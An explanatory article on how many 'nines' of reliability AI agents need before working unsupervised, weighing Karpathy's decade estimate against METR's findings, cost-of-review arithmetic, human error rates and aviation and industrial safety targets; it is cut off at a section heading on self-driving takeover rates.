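# Nines of Reliability and the Pace of AI Agent Autonomy

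## What does the claim about nines say, and who disputes it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a terminal, a web browser or a database. A system that opens a hotel's website, finds a booking, cancels it and files the refund claim is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to cancel is not, even if both use the same language model. Agents usually run in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model reaches the goal or gives up.

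In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had directed AI at Tesla and helped lead OpenAI in its early years, argued that agents would need about a decade to mature. One of his reasons was that getting a system to work nine times in ten is the easy part of making it reliable, and each further tenfold cut in failures takes as much work as the one before. If that is right, and if it makes progress slow, people will be checking agents' work for years.

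Karpathy had already described such checking in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a keynote that the start-up investor Y Combinator put online in June 2025. He used the code editor Cursor to illustrate what he called an "autonomy slider". At the low end, the programmer types and the tool completes the line. Further along, the tool rewrites a selected passage or a whole file, and at the high end it can change anything in the project. Karpathy stayed near the low end when the work mattered. An agent could produce a thousand lines of code instantly, but he still had to read them for bugs and security holes, so he asked for small pieces.

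An agent is unsupervised when it acts without a person approving each action or checking the result before it takes effect. Its mistakes can then do more harm. A programmer who catches a bad edit loses a few minutes, but a bad edit that nobody reads goes live. A failure rate that is only annoying under supervision can therefore be too high for unsupervised work.

The failure rate is the share of attempts that fail, or one minus the success rate. Engineers who deal with very small failure rates count the "nines" in the success rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold.

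| Success rate | Nines | Failure rate | Failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 0.001% | 10 |

For a success rate *s*, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *s*), which can be a fraction. An 80% success rate, for example, is about 0.7 nines. Counting nines makes large reductions in failures easier to see than percentages do. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the success rate by only 0.09 percentage points but eliminates 90% of failures.

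A failure rate also needs a unit, because an agent has different rates per step, per task and per day of operation. Nikhil Mungel, an engineer who took up Karpathy's argument in a guest article for VentureBeat, gives the example of a ten-step workflow. If each step succeeds 99% of the time (two nines) and the steps fail independently, the whole workflow succeeds about 90% of the time (roughly one nine).

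"Failure" can mean that an agent doesn't complete its task or that it takes a catastrophic action, one whose harm is severe and hard to undo. How often agents do each is a separate quantity. An agent that gives up halfway may have harmed nothing, while another may complete its task but delete a live database along the way. A test that checks only the finished product will count the second run as a success.

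### The "year of agents" and the "decade of agents"

Karpathy was responding to the slogan that 2025 would be the year of AI agents. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* quotes a January 2025 blog post in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Later that month, at Davos, OpenAI's chief product officer Kevin Weil predicted that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to doing things in the real world. His examples in Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) were modest, such as filling in forms and making restaurant reservations.

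The phrase was already widely used by the time of an engineering conference early that year. Wang (2025), in *Why Agent Engineering*, listed Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman among its advocates, and said that people who make such forecasts tend to confuse what they want with what will happen. His audience had just ranked "agents" second among the buzzwords they were tired of hearing.

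It is unclear who provoked Karpathy, and he said he did not know himself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, names Brockman. Blockchain.News dates a Brockman post on the subject to 6 October 2025, too late to have provoked Karpathy, who had already objected to the slogan in his June keynote. But Wang's list shows that people linked Brockman with the idea months before that.

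Karpathy raised the objection briefly in the keynote, telling his audience that talk of 2025 as the year of agents made him "very concerned". He said that this was the decade of agents and that people would have to stay in the loop. He made the case at length in October to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Yet he used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex every day, found them extremely impressive, and described himself as an optimist who was reacting to over-prediction in the industry. Fortune (2025) reports that he called his own timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public forecasts.

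### Two grounds for a decade

Karpathy gave Patel two reasons for expecting a long wait. He gave them more than an hour and a half apart, and they are easy to confuse.

The first was a list of missing abilities. He compared agents to an employee or an intern, and asked why nobody yet handed an intern's work to Claude or Codex. His answer was that they "just don't work". He said they lacked intelligence and were not multimodal enough, meaning they handled images, sound and video poorly compared with text. They could not do "computer use", which is operating ordinary programs through screen, mouse and keyboard. They also had no continual learning, so they would not remember later what a person had told them. He said working through all of this would take about ten years.

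Patel asked Karpathy why he said ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy appealed to intuition, drawn from some 15 years of watching people make predictions about AI and seeing how they turned out. The remaining problems struck him as hard but solvable, and when he averaged it out, he said, it "just feels like a decade". He gave no estimate for any single ability and no calculation of the total.

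Patel later asked why self-driving cars had taken so long. Karpathy, who had spent five years on the problem at Tesla, answered that some kinds of work have a very large gap between demo and product. He called closing that gap a "march of nines", in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and the second, third, fourth and fifth are still to come. He added that this experience "also enforced my timelines", evidently meaning that it reinforced them.

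So the nines support a number that Karpathy had already reached another way. He claimed that cutting failures from 10% to 1% takes as much work as cutting them from 1% to 0.1%. Getting from that claim to a date also requires knowing how fast the work gets done, which the claim does not specify. Karpathy did not tell Patel how many nines an agent needs, how long each one takes, or whether to count them per task or per hour.

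He also confined the large gap to cases where "the cost of failure is too high", and he granted that many industries, tasks and jobs may not be like that. Within software, he thought plenty of failures were tolerable in vibe coding, in which someone describes a program to a model and accepts the code more or less unread. He didn't think the same of production code, where one mistake may open a security hole that leaks the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He thought the worst case in software was in one respect worse than in driving, since there is hardly any bound on how bad it can get. By his own reasoning, then, the second ground gives no reason to expect a ten-year wait for agents that draft memos or build weekend prototypes.

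Karpathy's claim mixes the two kinds of failure distinguished above, which affects everything built on it. He counts nines by how often a thing "works", but justifies the need for them by the harm of a rare disaster. An agent could improve on one kind of failure without improving as much on the other.

The two grounds can also be hard to tell apart in practice, as in an example from Karpathy's keynote. He vibe-coded a small app that turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. He had a demo running on his laptop within hours, but adding logins, payments and a web address took another week, most of which he spent clicking through settings pages in a browser. This is the kind of gap between demo and product that he describes, but it had little to do with tools failing one time in ten. The coding tools of the time lacked the ability to do the clicking at all.

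### The other positions

Some of the dispute was over what "agent" means. The programmer Simon Willison, who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before he listened to the interview, attributed the disagreement to definitions in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025). He agreed that 2025 would certainly not bring agents that replace a human employee and keep learning on the job, but said that coding agents that are good at running tools in a loop had already arrived.

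Willison had come to that view slowly. He recalls in his review of 2025 that he began the year by predicting that agents would not happen, partly because everyone who used the term seemed to mean something different by it. In September he settled on a definition in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model.) The wording is close to a definition that Hannah Moran, an Anthropic employee, had offered at a workshop in May. Willison (2025) recorded hers with some relief after a day of talks that never defined the term. He also collected a definition from OpenAI's press material for its developer conference, which described an agent as a system that can do work "independently on behalf of the user".

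How much reliability the word "agent" implies depends on the definition. Under Willison's, a loop with tools is an agent however often it succeeds, and whether or not a programmer reads every line it writes. OpenAI's definition requires independence. Karpathy's comparison to an intern requires still more, because an employer expects an intern to learn the job. By Willison's definition, the year of agents had plainly come by late 2025, and Karpathy's daily use of Claude Code and Codex was evidence for it. His experience also showed the agents' limits, since they had been "net unhelpful" on nanochat, a compact chatbot project of his, where they kept pulling its unusual code back toward the way most people on the internet write such things.

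Mowshowitz thought it was premature to call 2025 the year of the agent. He suggested 2026, when he expected people to start getting real value from agents across a variety of tasks. To him, a decade was "an eternity", unless Karpathy was in effect asking for artificial general intelligence. Two of his objections were to Karpathy's first argument. Karpathy expected progress to need improvements on every front at once, whereas Mowshowitz thought that enough effort elsewhere could work around almost any single deficit. Mowshowitz also read Karpathy as expecting the next ten years of AI to look much like the last ten. He found this hard to believe because investment had grown so much and AI was already speeding up AI research. If this second objection holds, it also applies to the nines, since a fixed amount of work takes less time when more people and machines are doing it. Karpathy changed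 how he worked with coding agents after December 2025, only weeks after the interview.

Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and their colleagues at Princeton are closer to Karpathy's view. They argue that the reliability of agents lags behind their accuracy. Accuracy here means the average score on a set of tasks. Reliability includes whether an agent does equally well when it repeats the same task, which may not improve even if the average score rises.

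METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, instead expects agents to progress about as fast at high reliability as at lower reliability. Its main measure is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, at which an agent's predicted success rate is 50%, 80%, or some other stated level. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown along very similar trends, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. Users who need higher reliability would still be limited to shorter tasks at any given time. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), tasks that agents completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those they completed half the time.

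*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that depend on judgment than at coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Kapoor welcomed the new kind of task and was not surprised by the result.

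For the argument about nines, the weak point in METR's expectation is that both measured reliability levels are below the first nine, or 90%. The two measurements are also not fully independent. One of the original study's main authors explained in January that a single curve with two parameters produces both, so some of the similarity between the trends comes from the method (METR, 2026). The same author thinks that a 99% horizon is impossible to estimate without much larger and cleaner sets of tasks, and that some work, where reliability is critical and results are hard to check, is not worth automating below a success rate of about 98%.

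## Does equal work per nine mean slow progress?

Karpathy's premise is about work, but his conclusion is about years. To see what lies between them, suppose the premise is exactly true, so that every tenfold cut in failures takes the same effort. As a formula:

q = 10^(−E/c)

Here *q* is the failure rate, *E* is the total effort so far, and *c* is the effort each nine takes. Effort could be measured in engineer hours, dollars or computing. With no effort, *q* is 1 and every attempt fails. An effort of *c* brings failures down to 10%, 2*c* to 1%, and 3*c* to 0.1%.

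This is exponential decay, the curve that radioactive material follows. Each equal amount of work removes the same share of the remaining failures, and about 0.3*c* of work halves them. Karpathy told Patel that during his roughly five years at Tesla they went through "maybe three nines or two nines", though he said he didn't know the exact number. That is one nine every 20 to 30 months, which means that failures halved every six to nine months. Few technologies improve so fast. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Progress in nines looks slow only when measured by the success rate, which barely changes after the first few nines.

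### "Just as hard" and "ten times harder"

Reliability could also follow a harsher rule, a power law:

q = A·E^(−a)

The constant *A* sets the scale, and *a* sets how quickly the failure rate falls as effort grows. Solving for total effort gives (A/q)^(1/a), so each added nine multiplies the total by 10^(1/a), which is 10 if *a* is 1 and 100 if *a* is 0.5. The table gives the total effort under each rule, counting the effort for the first nine as 1.

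| Nines reached | Equal work per nine | Power law, a = 1 | Power law, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

Suppose a team reaches its first nine after a year of steady work. If each nine takes equal work, the team reaches the fifth four years later. Under the power law with *a* = 1, the second nine takes nine more years, and the team reaches the fifth in year 10,000.

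People who call each nine "just as hard" as the last and people who call it "ten times harder" disagree enormously if both mean the effort per nine. But the second group may mean the effort per *percentage point*. Even when every nine takes the same work, the effort per point rises tenfold with each nine, because the same work gains a tenth as many points.

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, uses both descriptions in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026). He writes that going from 90% to 99% is just as hard as getting to 90% was, and that 99.9% is just as hard again. He then describes effort rising "exponentially towards infinity" as software approaches perfection. If each nine takes equal work, perfection would take infinite work, since zero failures would require infinitely many nines. But the work grows slowly as failures become rarer, with a millionfold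 cut in failures taking only six times as much work as a tenfold cut.

Gorman's argument about money is better. Each nine takes equal effort but prevents fewer failures than the last. The second nine prevents 90,000 failures per million attempts, the third 9,000 and the fourth 900. At some point the next nine costs more than the failures it would prevent, so it makes sense to stop. He suspects that coding agents will reach this point while people are still in the loop, because checks good enough to go further are expensive. That is plausible for a single software team building its own checks. A company that develops models can justify going further, since one improvement to a model reaches all its customers.

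### From effort to years

Equal work per nine means equal time per nine only if people and machines supply that work at a constant rate. If the rate doubles, the time halves, and in AI the rate has been growing quickly. Patel told Karpathy in the same interview that the current build-out would multiply the world's available computing tenfold in a year or two. Global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to an Epoch AI finding in the notes to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). At that pace it grows tenfold in about 23 months.

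As an extreme case, suppose the effort that goes into reliability grew just as fast, tenfold every 23 months, starting from Tesla's rate. With equal work per nine, four more nines would take about two years. Progress would be tolerable even under the power law. With *a* = 1, each nine would take 23 months, and with *a* = 0.5, almost four years.

Those 23 months fall within the 20 to 30 that Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implies. Nines that arrive at a steady pace are therefore weak evidence that each takes the same work. A team would also see a steady pace if each nine took ten times the total effort of the last and the team's resources grew tenfold between nines. Karpathy recalled years, not hours of work or dollars, so we can't tell from his experience which rule holds.

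The difference would appear once growth in resources slowed. Nines would keep coming at a fixed pace if each took equal work, but under the power law each would take far longer than the one before. In any case, effort on reliability is unlikely to grow as fast as computing capacity, because developers also use that capacity to serve customers and teach models new abilities.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

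AI could itself increase the flow of effort. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much it already does. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

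The public evidence is weaker than the headline claim suggests. It rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

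Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could suggest a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased internal models rule that reading out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) Anthropic had said in an August report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low.

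Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" but also finds that some components of the research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article also links self-improvement to a faster launch schedule.

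Some of this conflict may arise because people are measuring different things. A lab can automate much of its work without moving much faster overall, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so in a simple model where experiments and labour matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because each further improvement is harder to find, she raises her estimate of the labour increase needed today to about ten times. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

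Counts of code are consistent with this. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, so it doesn't justify dividing the time per nine by eight, or by ten. METR's factor of two is more relevant because it describes the pace of results, including the effect of bottlenecks.

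Even so, this evidence describes benchmark scores, not failure rates at 99% or 99.9% reliability. METR calls the link between its figures and broader real-world ability uncertain. Cotra's point that improvements get harder and harder also counts against the premise that each nine takes equal work. If this holds for reliability, the work required is closer to the power law, and some of the extra effort only maintains the earlier pace.

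The two labs may also differ. METR examined only Anthropic, and it too found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. The evidence is good enough to take a doubled pace seriously, but not to assume that reliability is improving that fast across the industry.

### The decade, recalculated

If each nine takes 20 to 30 months, the four nines that Karpathy said a demo still lacks would take 80 to 120 months, or about 7 to 10 years. They would then arrive between mid-2032 and late 2035, counting from the October 2025 interview. This is close to Karpathy's intuitive estimate of a decade.

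If the time per nine is halved, the same four nines take 40 to 60 months and arrive between early 2029 and late 2030. METR's plausible range runs from a speed-up of 1.3, which gives about 5 to 8 years, to a speed-up of 3, which gives about 2 to 3 years. Each nine takes the same amount of work in all these cases.

| Nines needed, starting from one | At 20–30 months per nine | At 10–15 months per nine |
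|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7–2.5 years | 0.8–1.3 years |
| 3 | 3.3–5 years | 1.7–2.5 years |
| 4 | 5–7.5 years | 2.5–3.8 years |
| 5 | 6.7–10 years | 3.3–5 years |

The target matters as much as the pace. An agent that needs only three nines reaches them in 3.3 to 5 years at the old pace, exactly as long as an agent that needs five nines takes at the doubled pace. The number of nines a job requires depends on how serious its failures are, not on whether each nine takes equal work.

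Equal work per nine doesn't determine where an agent starts, either. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has about 0.7 nines, so it needs another 6 to 9 months at Tesla's pace to reach the first nine. One that succeeds half the time has 0.3 nines and needs 14 to 21 months. The starting point also depends on the unit of work. In Mungel's ten-step workflow, counting per task instead of per step lowers it by about one nine, though the effort to add each nine stays the same.

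The conclusion also depends on Tesla's pace being a fair guide to agents, and Karpathy gave reasons why agents could progress faster or slower. He agreed with Patel that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", and said one would expect much faster adoption in software. He also called general software engineering a much harder problem than driving in some ways, because it is so much broader. If he is right on both counts, the work gets done faster but each nine requires more of it, so a nine could take more or less time than 20 to 30 months.

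Finally, progress may not be slow, because users may have easier ways to gain a nine than improving the agent itself, such as giving it narrower tasks or adding automatic checks. If a test catches 90% of an agent's errors before they take effect, and the agent can then correct them or hand the case to a person, the rate of harmful errors falls tenfold, which adds a nine without a better model.

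## How many nines does unsupervised work need?

The more steps a task has, the more reliable each one must be. If all *n* steps must succeed, and each does so independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. Mungel's ten-step workflow in VentureBeat is the case where *n* = 10.

| Steps in the task | Task success at 99% per step | At 99.9% per step | At 99.99% per step |
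|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will fail most 100-step tasks. To complete 90% of 1,000-step tasks, an agent can fail at only about one step in 10,000. By this calculation, a task ten times longer requires one more nine of per-step reliability to keep the same success rate.

### Repairs and clusters

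Real agents depart from the formula because they can recover from many errors. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the tests, see the error and fix it. If an agent fails at 1% of its steps but repairs nine in ten of those failures, it completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of recovery by deliberately making the agents' tools fail with a probability of 0.2, through faults such as timeouts and rejected logins. If every fault had ruined a task, success rates would have dropped by at least a fifth. For most of the 15 models, they barely dropped. But a timeout usually returns an error, while a misread date or a refund to the wrong customer may not. Some steps also can't be undone, such as sending an email to ten thousand people.

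Failures also cluster, which can make the formula very inaccurate, as an example from human data entry shows. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* covers four research sites where staff entered the data twice to catch mistakes. At the worst site, 2.12% of the values were wrong, and each participant's record held about 690 values. If the errors had been independent, fewer than one record in a million would have been error-free. In fact, 56% were error-free, because the errors were concentrated in the other records, which averaged about 33 errors each.

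A likely cause of clustered failures in agents is a dependency that many steps share, such as a login service. Mungel warns in VentureBeat that outages in these dependencies will dominate a workflow's failures unless engineers harden them. Outages that stop one task in twenty cap the success rate at 95%, however good the model is at each step.

### When review stops paying

Whether an agent can work unsupervised also depends on what its failures cost. Let *q* be its failure rate per task, *L* the average loss from a failure, *d* the share of failures that a reviewer catches in time, and *R* the cost of reviewing one task. Review prevents an expected loss of q·d·L per task. It is worth skipping when that is less than *R*, that is, when

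q < R/(d·L)

Suppose a reviewer who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each task, at a cost of $5, and catches 80% of failures. If a failure costs $500, review costs more than it saves once the failure rate is below 1.25%, or about 1.9 nines. If a failure costs $50,000, a hundred times as much, the threshold is two nines higher, at a failure rate of 0.0125%, or 3.9 nines.

The 80% figure is plausible. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) cites error rates of 16.4% to 30% for human inspection in other fields. If those errors were all missed defects, inspectors caught 70% to 84% of defects.

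Factories face the same choice with parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes an "all-or-none rule" from W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. Under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. The formula above has the same property, because if all tasks are alike, review is worthwhile either for every task or for none.

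Tasks are rarely all alike, so sorting them by the agent's confidence can reduce the need for review. Suppose an agent fails at 5% of its tasks and each failure costs $500. Judged by that average, all of its work needs review. But if it fails at 0.5% of the tasks it is confident about and 9.5% of the rest, and the two groups are the same size, half of its work can go unreviewed without any improvement in the model. This works only if the agent's confidence predicts its success. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had generally become better at telling their successes from their failures in simulated customer service, but not in general assistant tasks, where some of the newest were worse.

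The rule is easy to misuse in two ways. One is to base *L* on a typical failure. Suppose that 999 failures in 1,000 cost $100 each and the last costs $1 million. The average loss is then about $1,100, and the $5 review is worth its cost only if the failure rate is above 0.57%. Someone who overlooked the rare disaster would put that threshold at 6.25%. Most of the expected loss comes from the disaster, which a short trial would probably miss.

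The threshold is the failure rate below which review costs more than it saves, and the other mistake is to treat it as a standard of quality. If reviewing a long piece of code takes $100 of a programmer's time and a failure costs $500, review stops being worthwhile once the failure rate drops below 25%. But at 20%, failures still cost an average of $100 per task, so if the task is worth $50, nobody should give it to the agent, with or without review. Automatic checks can also remain worthwhile long after human review has stopped. One that costs five cents and catches as much as the $5 review is worth running until the failure rate falls to a hundredth of that review's threshold.

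### Stated targets

In *New Paper*, a post about their group's study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs three to five nines of accuracy per task. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that. The range is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it describes how accurate an agent must be before it no longer matters that its failures are unpredictable. An agent whose failures were easy to foresee might need fewer nines.

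Under the break-even rule with a $5 review, unsupervised work needs three nines if its average failure costs about $6,250 and five nines if it costs $625,000. Three to five nines is reasonable for high-stakes work but excessive for a job whose failures cost $500.

Rabanser and colleagues also cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. But the US regulator's guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), applies the limit of about one in a billion per flight hour separately to each failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. An aircraft can have many such conditions.

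The figure of one per billion flight hours goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That left one per ten million hours. They then assumed that the systems could fail catastrophically in no more than a hundred ways, and gave each an equal share of the allowance. The figure therefore rests on two rough estimates and a convenient division. The FAA keeps it because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable.

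The FAA's limits on failures follow a pattern similar to the break-even rule. It allows at most about one minor failure in 1,000 flight hours, one major failure in 100,000, one hazardous failure in 10 million and one catastrophic failure in a billion. Each step up in severity requires two more nines. Failures that don't affect safety have no limit.

Industrial control uses safety integrity levels (SILs) to rate functions that return equipment to a safe state, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. At the top level, SIL 4, a function that is needed less than once a year has a probability of between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of failing each time it is needed, according to Lundteigen (2026) in *Functional Safety*. Rabanser and colleagues list SIL 4 as *less* than one in 100,000, but Lundteigen describes rates that low as unrealistic. Some industries consider even SIL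 4 unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

| Target | Permitted failure rate | Unit | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues, high-stakes autonomous work | 0.1% to 0.001% | Per task | An incorrect result |
| FAA, catastrophic failure condition | About 1 in a billion | Per flight hour, for each condition | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft |
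| SIL 4, function rarely needed | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Per demand | The safety function does not work when needed |
| SIL 4, function in frequent or constant use | 1 to 10 in a billion | Per hour | A dangerous failure of the safety function |

These rates must be converted to the same unit before they can be compared. An agent that does ten tasks an hour with five nines per task fails about once every 10,000 hours. To fail only once in a billion hours, it would need ten nines per task. But the aviation limit covers only catastrophes, so it does not justify requiring ten nines for ordinary task completion. SIL 4 applies to the safety system that guards against a machine's failures, so its closest counterpart in an agent system is the software that blocks dangerous commands rather than the model that issues them.

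### How often skilled people fail

People do a lot of unsupervised work with fewer nines than this. Garza and colleagues pooled studies of clinical research data published between 1978 and 2008. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* (Berdot, Gillaizeau and colleagues, 2013) reviewed studies in which observers followed hospital nurses and compared each dose they gave with the prescription.

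| Task | Unit | Error rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person types in data from a form | Per field | 0.29% | 2.5 |
| Two people type it in and a third settles differences | Per field | 0.14% | 2.9 |
| Someone extracts data from medical records | Per field | 6.57% | 1.2 |
| A nurse gives a drug, any error except timing | Per dose | 10.5% | 1.0 |
| A nurse gives a drug, wrong dose only | Per dose | 1.4% | 1.9 |

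The first three rates are pooled averages and the last two are medians across studies, and all of them summarize widely varying results. Garza and colleagues found rates from 2 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields, and rates at the four West African sites, which belonged to one project, differed more than a hundredfold. The rates also depend on what counts as an error. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an error rate of about 30% when one person extracts data from research articles, regardless of experience, but that figure includes any small discrepancy.

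The hospital figure is the most surprising, because giving the drug is the last step at which anyone can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. *Drug administration errors in Latin America* reports a similar median error rate of 9.7%, again without timing errors. Yet Berdot and colleagues found no fatal errors in the 18 studies whose results they could grade by severity, and most of the errors were minor. One nine per dose is tolerable only because the rate of serious harm is much lower. A fair comparison with an agent must therefore define failure the same way for both, and should preferably count severe harm separately.

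A natural benchmark for software is the change fail rate. Google DORA's *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025) defines it as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. A team can calculate this rate separately for changes written by people and by agents. But the rate would miss a security hole that nobody notices for a year.

### Must an agent match people?

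An agent that fails more often than a person can still cost less overall. Suppose a person charges $20 for a task and fails 2% of the time, while an agent charges $1 and fails 4% of the time. If a failure costs $500, the average cost per task, including failures, is $30 for the person and $21 for the agent. If a failure costs $5,000, the averages are $120 and $201. The agent's failure rate can exceed the person's by up to the saving per task divided by the loss per failure before the agent becomes more expensive. That margin is 3.8 percentage points when a failure costs $500 but only 0.38 when it costs $5,000, so the agent has to come closer to the person's reliability as failures become more expensive.

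An agent may also need to be more reliable than a person. Workplaces have built their checks around the mistakes people tend to make, and an agent may make different ones. Two agents with the same accuracy can also differ in how easy their failures are to manage. Rabanser and colleagues contrast an agent that always fails on the same identifiable tasks with one that fails on different tasks each time. An employer can give the first agent's problem tasks to a person, but can't tell in advance which tasks the second will fail.

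But an agent should be compared with the human arrangement it would replace, which often involves more than one person. In the pooled data, double entry had half the error rate of single entry, so an agent that only matches one typist would make more errors than an office that uses two.

### One flaw, a million decisions

A flaw in a model can affect every copy of it, while a person's bad habit affects only that person's work. If a thousand clerks each make a thousand decisions, and each decision has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, they will make about 1,000 mistakes in total, and rarely many more or fewer.

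Now suppose that one model makes all million decisions. There is a 1% chance that it has a hidden flaw that ruins 10% of them, or 100,000, and otherwise it makes no mistakes. Its expected failure rate is also 0.1%. If every failure costs the same amount, the expected loss is equal in both cases. But if losses grow faster than the number of failures, as when a company can survive 1,000 wrong refunds but not 100,000, the single model has a higher expected loss at the same failure rate. The break-even rule doesn't account for this because it is calculated for each task separately.

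One advantage of scale is that a single fix can remove the flaw from every copy once someone finds it, whereas a thousand clerks would each need retraining. How much this helps depends on how quickly someone notices the flaw, which may take a while because nobody reads unsupervised work as it goes out.

Running more tasks also raises the reliability needed to avoid the worst failures. To expect less than one catastrophe in 100 million tasks, an agent needs a catastrophe rate below one in 100 million, or more than eight nines on that measure. The FAA sets a similar target for aviation, expecting a catastrophic failure condition not to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a given type. It also doesn't accept a low calculated probability as sufficient evidence. Manufacturers must look for common causes that could defeat several safeguards at once, and must design the aircraft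 so that no single failure is catastrophic. An agent's developer can apply the same principle by, for example, withholding permission to delete a live database and its backups in one session. The model then needs fewer nines because one mistake can do less damage.

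## How long did self-driving cars take to add nines?

Karpathy's sense of how slowly nines arrive comes from self-driving cars. The earliest demonstration he mentioned to Patel was in 1986, when a Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads. Around 2014, about three years before he joined Tesla, a friend gave him a ride around Palo Alto in a car from the company now called Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought self-driving was very close. Electrek (2025) reports that in his June keynote he had dated the ride to 2013 and said it lasted about 30 minutes with no interventions.

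How long the rest took depends on when one starts and stops counting. Google's self-driving project began in 2009 and became Waymo in 2016, as Dmitri Dolgov, one of its first engineers, recalled in an interview with the investor a16z. Waymo (2023) published results from its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023, about 14 years after the project began and nine or ten after Karpathy's ride. Karpathy would stop counting later. He told Patel that it's wrong to say self-driving took a decade, because it isn't finished, and that by self-driving he means a scale at which people no longer need a driver's license.

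A single flawless ride is weak evidence of how many nines a car has. Google reported that in 2015 a human took over about once every 1,250 miles. If Karpathy's ride covered 15 miles, a car with that takeover rate would complete about 99 in 100 such rides without help, which is almost two nines per ride. A passenger on one flawless ride could not tell that car from one with five nines per ride.

### Miles between takeovers

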